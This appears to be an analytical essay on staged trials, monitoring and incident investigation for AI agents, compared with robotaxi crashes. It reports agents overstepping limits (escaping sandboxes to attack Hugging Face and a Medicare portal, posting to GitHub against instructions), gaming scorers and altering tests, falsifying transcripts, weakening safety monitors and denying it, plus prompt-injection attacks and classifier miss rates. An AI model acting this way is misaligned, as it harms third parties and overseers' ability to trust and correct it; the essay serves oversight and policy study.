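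Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the change, but customers chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not the rates of such harm in ordinary use.

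The classifier's miss rate varies widely between tests. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes another test, in which researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code tasks such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job. They varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

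| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases from Anthropic's own staff | 52 | 17% |
| Tasks from the Hong Kong and Zurich researchers | 142 | 81% |

Some of the variation comes from changes to the classifier between tests, some from chance, and some from the type of case. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some code is not permission to overwrite its shared history. Vague requests make this mistake more likely,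 so predicting the miss rate in ordinary use requires knowing how often users make them.

The number of blocked actions also doesn't show how much harm a classifier prevents. As evidence that auto mode is useful, Anthropic cites its customer Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of sessions include a block. But the classifier also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

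The developers of a similar reviewer for the coding tool Cursor also checked its consistency by running the same cases repeatedly, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the developers usually found that its instructions were unclear and tightened them.

OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of invented cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot catch harm done inside the sandbox. They also write that it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

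### Monitors that review afterwards

A blocking monitor has to be fast because the agent waits for its decision. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can take longer and read the whole record, but it can only limit harm that has already begun.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor of this second type for the coding agents its own staff use. Shapiro, in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026), reports that a model read the complete record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, and rated its severity within 30 minutes of the session ending. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic and reviewed tens of millions of sessions over about five months. About 1,000 sessions produced moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no session reached the highest level.

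OpenAI labelled three types of misbehaviour "common", meaning less than 1% of traffic: getting around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and hiding uncertainty from the user. Less often, agents asked for unnecessary confirmations or altered a test so that faulty code would pass. Unauthorised data transfers and destructive actions were rare but more serious. OpenAI found no confirmed case of sabotage, deliberate underperformance or scheming (covertly pursuing the agent's own goals).

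These frequencies count only what the monitor detected. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, which is encouraging, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice. Also, if there were 30 reports, flagging all of them would still be consistent with a miss rate of 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet say with confidence what share of misbehaviour the monitor missed.

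The thirty-minute delay also starts only when the task ends, so the wait for an alert can be much longer on long tasks. If an agent deletes data in the first minute of an eight-hour run, the alert may come eight and a half hours later. OpenAI said it planned to let the monitor block high-risk actions before they happened.

By late October 2026, OpenAI was checking its staff's coding agents at the end of each turn, which is the agent's work between one user message and the next. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company was also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For some other traffic, a lightweight detector screens the activity first, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what it doesn't flag to a more thorough reviewer. The company can use this sample to estimate how much the detector misses, but not how much both the detector and the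 reviewer miss.

Monitoring can now prompt a fast response. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, a monitor in September flagged a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The alert came in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is still a long delay for software that can run several commands a minute. Monitoring also has to stay on, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases in October in which it did not stay fully on.

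### The trial that OpenAI paused and restored

The most detailed public account of a staged trial for an AI agent is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The model in the trial can work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI first gave monitored access to a limited number of its own staff.

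During this use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. Earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user when they met an obstacle, so tests designed for shorter tasks did little to predict how a more persistent model would behave.

In one case, the model was told to post a result only on the company's internal messaging system, but it also posted it on the public site GitHub. Staff quickly closed the post. By then other people had seen the method, a faster way to train a small language model, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public contest cited it. Nothing suggests that the leak hurt anyone, but it shows that a rollback can do little once information is public.

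OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. Engineers added a monitor that follows the entire trajectory and can pause a session. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue. The tester study is a reason to check how well people make this decision.

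OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had not seen any serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI did not publish the number of runs in the replay, the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught before and after the changes, the false alarm rate, or how much the model had been used. It also gave no stopping rule, meaning a result that would have kept access closed or would close it again. Without the number of runs, nobody outside the company can judge the replay. If it included 20 serious actions and the monitor caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be about 15%.

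Replaying an agent's run is also less exact than Waymo's replays of takeovers, which covered only a few seconds of driving. OpenAI had to imperfectly reconstruct a whole working environment, and the model's behaviour is partly random, so the model did not always attempt the same action again. If a replayed run contains no unwanted action, the model may have approached the task differently, in which case the run does not test the monitor.

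OpenAI does not make clear whether the engineers had designed the safeguards around the same cases they replayed. Apollo Research avoided this problem in its work on auto mode by withholding one set of attacks from Anthropic. After the improvements, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

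The severity ratings should also be reviewed. One action rated "low-severity" was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. A safety engineer would want to know what the command could have destroyed, because a similar command might run next time.

The trial worked as a way of finding faults. Few people had access, staff noticed the problem, and OpenAI stopped and made changes before giving anyone else the model. However, the trial is weak evidence that serious failures are now rare, because several weeks of limited use, with no published figure for how much the model was used, are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

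OpenAI has since added an earlier check. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it stays within its instructions and permissions, before staff could use it at all. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to try, so the monitors may miss more of its misbehaviour. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next one's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. The drop in flags therefore doesn't show on its own that Astra behaves better, though other tests support OpenAI's view that it does.

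OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a release to outside customers in which a small group of testers would receive the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first. It also explains that when the monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

A model can also fail to reach the next stage. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because internal tests showed more deception than in earlier models.

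### A browser agent's first thousand users

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying customers a Chrome extension that lets its Claude model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. In one test before Anthropic added new defences, Claude read an email with instructions to delete the user's messages, supposedly for security reasons, and deleted them.

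In the trial described in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, users chose which sites Claude could access, and Claude normally asked before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services. It also ran 123 test cases in a mode with fewer confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

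The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. That is high for an agent that reads emails from strangers. An agent that met ten independent attacks of this kind would have a 70% chance of obeying at least one. How often that would happen to a real user depends on how common such attacks are, which the test could not measure.

The Claude in Chrome extension is now available on every paid plan, and by default a classifier approves its actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the original attacks work against the company's recent models, so Anthropic wrote a harder test. On that test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against an older model with the best safeguards of November 2025. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against two of the newer models and 0.3% succeeded against a third, all of low severity.

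An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested Anthropic's coding agent in auto mode against 72 other attack scenarios, including some in a browser, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If every attempt were independent, this would put the attack success rate below about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are likely to have similar results, and treating only the 72 scenarios as independent raises that limit to about 4%.

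Anthropic trained its defences on attacks seen in real use as well as laboratory ones. The pilot may have produced a useful safety record, but Anthropic's announcement of the full release does not give the number of attacks pilot users encountered or the number of harmful actions. The published case for expanding from 1,000 users to all paying customers therefore rests on laboratory tests.

### Why growing trust is not evidence of safety

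In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

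Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the reasons for interruptions give it only limited support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical information. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists.

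Anthropic also argues in the study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is an estimate by the research organisation METR that one of Anthropic's models could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that task difficulty and running time are not directly comparable. The estimate also measures only whether a model can finish a long task, not whether it avoids causing harm along the way.

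Users trust an agent more as they use it without visible problems, but one user's experience is weak evidence about rare harm. Suppose an agent causes serious damage once in every 1,000 sessions. A user has a 95% chance of completing 50 sessions without damage, and a 47% chance of completing 750. Nearly half of the users with 750 sessions would therefore have seen no damage, and might reasonably see no need to check the agent's work. Yet across 100,000 such users, the agent would cause serious damage about 75,000 times.

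People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group. Someone whose agent deleted a project in the third week may have stopped using the agent, and would then be missing from the figures for experienced users. Other users may not know that anything went wrong. If an agent leaves a security flaw in a program, the flaw may harm the program's customers months later.

The developer's usage data cannot easily fill this gap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and judged whether each appeared to succeed, for example because the code passed its tests, but could not observe what happened to the work afterwards. It found that one instruction from an expert leads to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If each action carried the same risk, an expert's instruction would be about 2.4 times as risky as a novice's. The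 study did not measure harm, so it cannot show whether experts reduce that risk by choosing safer tasks or giving clearer instructions.

Developers could make usage data much more informative by counting harmful actions per 100,000 sessions in each approval mode, using a definition of harm fixed in advance. They would also need to check a random sample of sessions that no monitor had flagged, and follow up on some of them weeks later. A rise in automatic approval only shows that people trust the agent more, so developers could use the harm rate to judge whether that trust is justified.

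## Investigations of trials that went wrong

An investigator starts from a single failure and tries to establish why it happened and why nobody prevented it. Investigators choose cases because they went wrong, so their reports cannot show how common such failures are. Developers need data from many miles or sessions to estimate how often a system causes harm.

A single case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen, and it can reveal a missing safeguard that would not be visible in a crash rate. The most useful details to compare across cases are what the monitor had to do, who noticed the failure and how quickly, who investigated, and what changed afterwards.

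### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed, was streaming a television show on her phone.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

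| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 second | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver begins to steer |

The car was about 100 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian. The software kept tracking her but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

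Automatic braking could also have helped, but Uber had restricted it. Uber's software did not brake hard when it calculated that a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver instead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for the last second would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 23. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them.

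Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A camera recorded the remaining driver, but managers rarely reviewed the video to check whether drivers were paying attention. Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

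The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the loss of vigilance that Koopman and Osyk describe. The findings about Uber are more useful for preventing another crash, because if Uber had only replaced the driver, the new one would still have been alone in the same car, on the same 11-mile loop, with nobody checking the video.

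After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's safety systems on. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Its engineers already knew the details of this crash, so the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

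The NTSB can only recommend changes. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to make companies' safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, and the self-assessments are still voluntary.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with no safety driver. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. According to CarExpert, the software mistook the impact for a side-on collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

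Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but not when a person is under the car. Cruise's vehicles had driven more than 5 million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which was evidence of how well they avoided people but not of how they would behave after hitting one.

Nobody was aboard the car, so Cruise had to find out what had happened from its data and from staff who went to the scene. Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with officials. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) made public, Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes, but it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. A longer video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from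 other data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day. Senior staff were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. They did not mention the dragging to officials because they planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also never told journalists about the dragging.

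The California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise's driverless service stopped in every market and that the chief executive resigned.

Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. It did not interview the officials who said Cruise had misled them, and it could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen. Its assignment did not include the safety of the cars, though an engineering firm, Exponent, separately analysed the technical cause. Smith (2024) pointed out that the report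 quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's, although GM was also a client.

Quinn Emanuel had excellent access but answered only the questions its clients had asked. Cruise's incomplete briefings to regulators were a serious failure in themselves, because officials supervising a staged trial cannot decide whether to send a company back a stage if they do not know what its car did.

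### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI agent can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately in environments cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had planned a laboratory test, but the agents got out of these environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

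METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied some private data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

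OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a forbidden message board and others reach the internet | Leaders of the July response did not know the significance of the messages |
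| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service | Blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
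| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the connection | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

In its first public statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team responded to an internal alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and contacted the FBI. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know about its agents' role until about a week after the breach.

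OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had tuned them for the investigation using what it already knew about the attack, so the claim may overstate how well they would have worked. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. In June, staff traced one to the right test but let the test continue.

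Uber and OpenAI had both switched off protective systems during a test, so Uber depended heavily on a driver, who was inattentive, and OpenAI on an isolated environment, which had unknown flaws. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It had left them out for a legitimate reason, to learn what the model could do without them, but their absence made the isolation and monitoring more important.

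On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could still take about 150 actions in that time.

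### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, access that outsiders rarely get.

OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt by the agents to find the test's answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

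OpenAI's own analysis suggests that the tasks were a cause of the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some were impossible. OpenAI is now training agents to report a broken task or stop safely, which addresses this cause more directly than stronger isolation does.

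The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the cases they saw were small, but anyone investigating an agent has to consider whether it altered its own record, which crash investigators rarely have to do with a car. Logs therefore need to be protected from tampering by the agent.

The team had less freedom than the NTSB. OpenAI set the dates the team could study, and the agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information, though METR reports that it removed nothing important beyond what the report states. The team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which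 it describes as often unreliable.

METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not depend on companies' invitations.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to notice a smaller intrusion in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal held only aggregated data, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government's systems did not detect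 the intrusion.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts".

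OpenAI sent the warning to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The government was responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI could probably have shortened it by phoning a senior official.

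The delay mattered even though this agent apparently did little damage. Until staff fixed the portal, somebody else could have found the same flaw and used it deliberately. OpenAI could have warned the agency while still working out exactly what its agent had done.

A retrospective review can miss incidents that the reviewers do not know to look for. The August discovery of the Medicare breach therefore does not show that OpenAI has found every similar breach from June.

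### Faster detection and weakened monitoring

By September, detection was much faster. In the case The Tribune reported, a monitor flagged a model in training within about 15 minutes of it reaching the internet, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the activity.

Most of that delay came after someone had started investigating. If OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe, its new rule required a pause much sooner, unless staff could show the alert was false. A company that reports only how quickly its monitor raises an alert can therefore make its safeguards look better than they are. Operators of a staged trial should measure the time until the agent actually stops, including the time people take to decide.

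In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, though it considered excessive persistence a possible, harmless one.

These cases can also weaken evidence collected before anyone noticed the problem. If an agent weakens its monitor on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, the lack of alerts during those four days does not show that the agent operated safely. The operator needs a separate record, which the agent cannot alter, of when the monitor was working, and should count only those hours toward the trial's exposure.

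### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began the collection for a report on risks in February and March 2026, and adds new cases as it finds them.

METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests of models' abilities, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. It found 24 more by using an AI agent to search public documents. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards (reports published with new models) and three were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two cases anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

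An AI model graded each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. The catalogue is therefore a good source of situations for testing a monitor.

METR's catalogue of incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave, because METR did not count the tasks that agents completed without incident. It also selected the most interesting of its own cases, and for the rest it depended on what companies had noticed and chosen to publish. Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, but this may only mean that it describes its incidents in more detail. If two developers each had 100 incidents, and one published 20 while the other published two, a catalogue would make the more open company look ten times as dangerous.

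METR acknowledges that the most serious cases may also be missing because companies did not catch them or did not report them. It found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if companies had applied it. The same may not be true of later incidents, given the falsified Hugging Face transcripts and the weakened monitoring disclosed in October.

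### Crash investigation and voluntary disclosure

A fatal car crash is hard to hide. In Tempe, the police arrived six minutes after the impact, and a federal agency then investigated the driver, the company and the state. An AI agent's break-in to a computer system may be easier to hide, because the developer may hold most of the evidence and be the only organisation that knows whose agent was responsible.

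| Case | Time until the company understood what had happened | What it then told others |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | About 6 hours | Its first briefings left out the dragging |
| Hugging Face | About 9 days from the first break-in | Told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | Told the government at least 29 days later |

Cruise also controlled its car's data, so the comparison does not entirely favour vehicles. On the night of the crash, Cruise gave the police the 14-second video, and they let the company take the car away instead of impounding it. But regulators had the power to demand more evidence from Cruise and suspend its permit.

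Arnold and Llerena, two legal scholars quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate serious AI incidents. They point out that the NTSB can subpoena evidence, whereas, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. Congress also barred the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board's investigators can concentrate on preventing the next accident.

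Voluntary investigations have been faster than official ones. OpenAI and METR published their reports 36 days after OpenAI first disclosed its role, while the NTSB took 20 months to complete its Tempe report. A developer might replace an AI model several times in 20 months, so an official investigator of agents would probably have to publish early findings within weeks and a fuller account of the causes later.

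Disclosure rules also have gaps. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reported in late 2025 that the United States had no central database of AI incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. An internal agent was also responsible for the Medicare breach, and the September incident happened during training. Rules that apply only after a product's release would miss all three. California's vehicle rules, by contrast, apply from the first test on a public road.

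Australia plans to close part of this gap by requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and will introduce legislation in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That seems sensible, because a company that expects punishment for every disclosure has a reason not to look for incidents.

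Some technology companies have proposed a reporting scheme run by a body called SAFE. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve evidence, report certain near misses, and tell affected organisations as soon as possible. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. A company would have to report what happened even if it believed its agent was in a simulation.

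Counting from 12 August, the four-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 18 August, more than three weeks before it emailed the Australian government. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

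## Why trial evidence carries less far on an open network

Predicting future safety from past safe operation assumes that the operator notices mishaps. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach of 19 June until 12 August 2026, so any earlier count of its mishaps would have left it out. The prediction also assumes that the operating domain stays the same, that harm stays inside the trial area, that runs fail independently, that the system doesn't change, that it behaves the same whether or not it is watched, and that it can stop safely. Robotaxis meet most of these conditions imperfectly, and an agent on the open web can fail to meet several at once.

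### The operating domain stays the same

In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car that stays in one city enters a new domain when winter turns to summer. A company can count rainy days and measure traffic, then argue that the new domain is no worse than the old one. Transport regulators, American medical device officials and industrial electronics standards all allow such arguments, but their rules do not specify how much weight to give them relative to new test results.

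Nobody has comparable statistics for the web, and some people who write web pages are reacting to agents. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed about 12,000 prompt injections on 9,676 pages. With two smaller sources included, about 87% of the instructions they found were invisible to human readers. Many came from site owners trying to detect AI systems or keep them away from their content, rather than from criminals.

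By that count, about one page in 124,000 carries such an instruction. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks and reads ten randomly chosen pages for each has a 45% chance of never encountering one, so even an agent that obeyed every injected instruction it read could easily finish the trial with a clean record. The true frequency is probably higher, because the researchers searched for known phrases, mostly missed instructions in other languages, and could not see those that a site shows only to agents.

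Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise 100 of these pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its HTML, which often reveals that the instruction is hidden. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. These rates are low, but most of the instructions were fixed messages that site owners had copied from a few templates, and the researchers expect later ones to target particular agents.

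People who tailor their attacks already succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which makes an attack easier, but a real attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 92%.

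An agent's mishap rate therefore depends partly on how many people are attacking it. The number of attackers could be close to zero during a trial with 1,000 users and jump when the agent has ten million. A robotaxi company also faces new conditions when it expands, but hazards such as rain do not become more frequent because more robotaxis are on the road.

An agent's domain also includes the length of its tasks. A trial of ten-minute tasks cannot show whether an agent still remembers a restriction after ten hours. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks.

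### Harm stays inside the trial area

A robotaxi mostly endangers people within a few metres of it, so running ten cars in one suburb limits both the number of crashes and the number of people each crash can hurt. Limiting an agent to ten tasks a day limits how often it can fail but not how many people each failure can harm, because a single task is enough to publish a customer database with a million names in it.

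Agents in a trial may also harm people who have nothing to do with it. OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that others uploaded users' files to public websites to get around the limits of their tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes the people who give an agent its authority from those its actions affect. The people affected need their own way to learn what happened and get it put right. The trial's operator also needs that channel, because its logs may not show damage on somebody else's computer.

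Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm its developer is trying to forecast. Carmakers have the same problem on public roads, but they can reduce the risk by putting a safety driver in the car and keeping it slow. Slowing an agent down does not reduce the damage if it sends a confidential file to the wrong address.

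### Somebody notices each mishap

When a robotaxi hits something, its sensors usually record the impact, and any other driver involved has a reason to complain. Companies still miss some events, such as a cyclist swerving to avoid the car, but they are unlikely to overlook an injury for weeks.

Agents can fail without leaving an obvious sign. In the prompt-injection competition, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met a test of concealment. All 8,648 successful attacks are therefore examples of harm that a user might not have noticed. Mediafax describes an incident in which an agent used somebody else's exposed access key. That incident took ten days to discover, and another took about three weeks.

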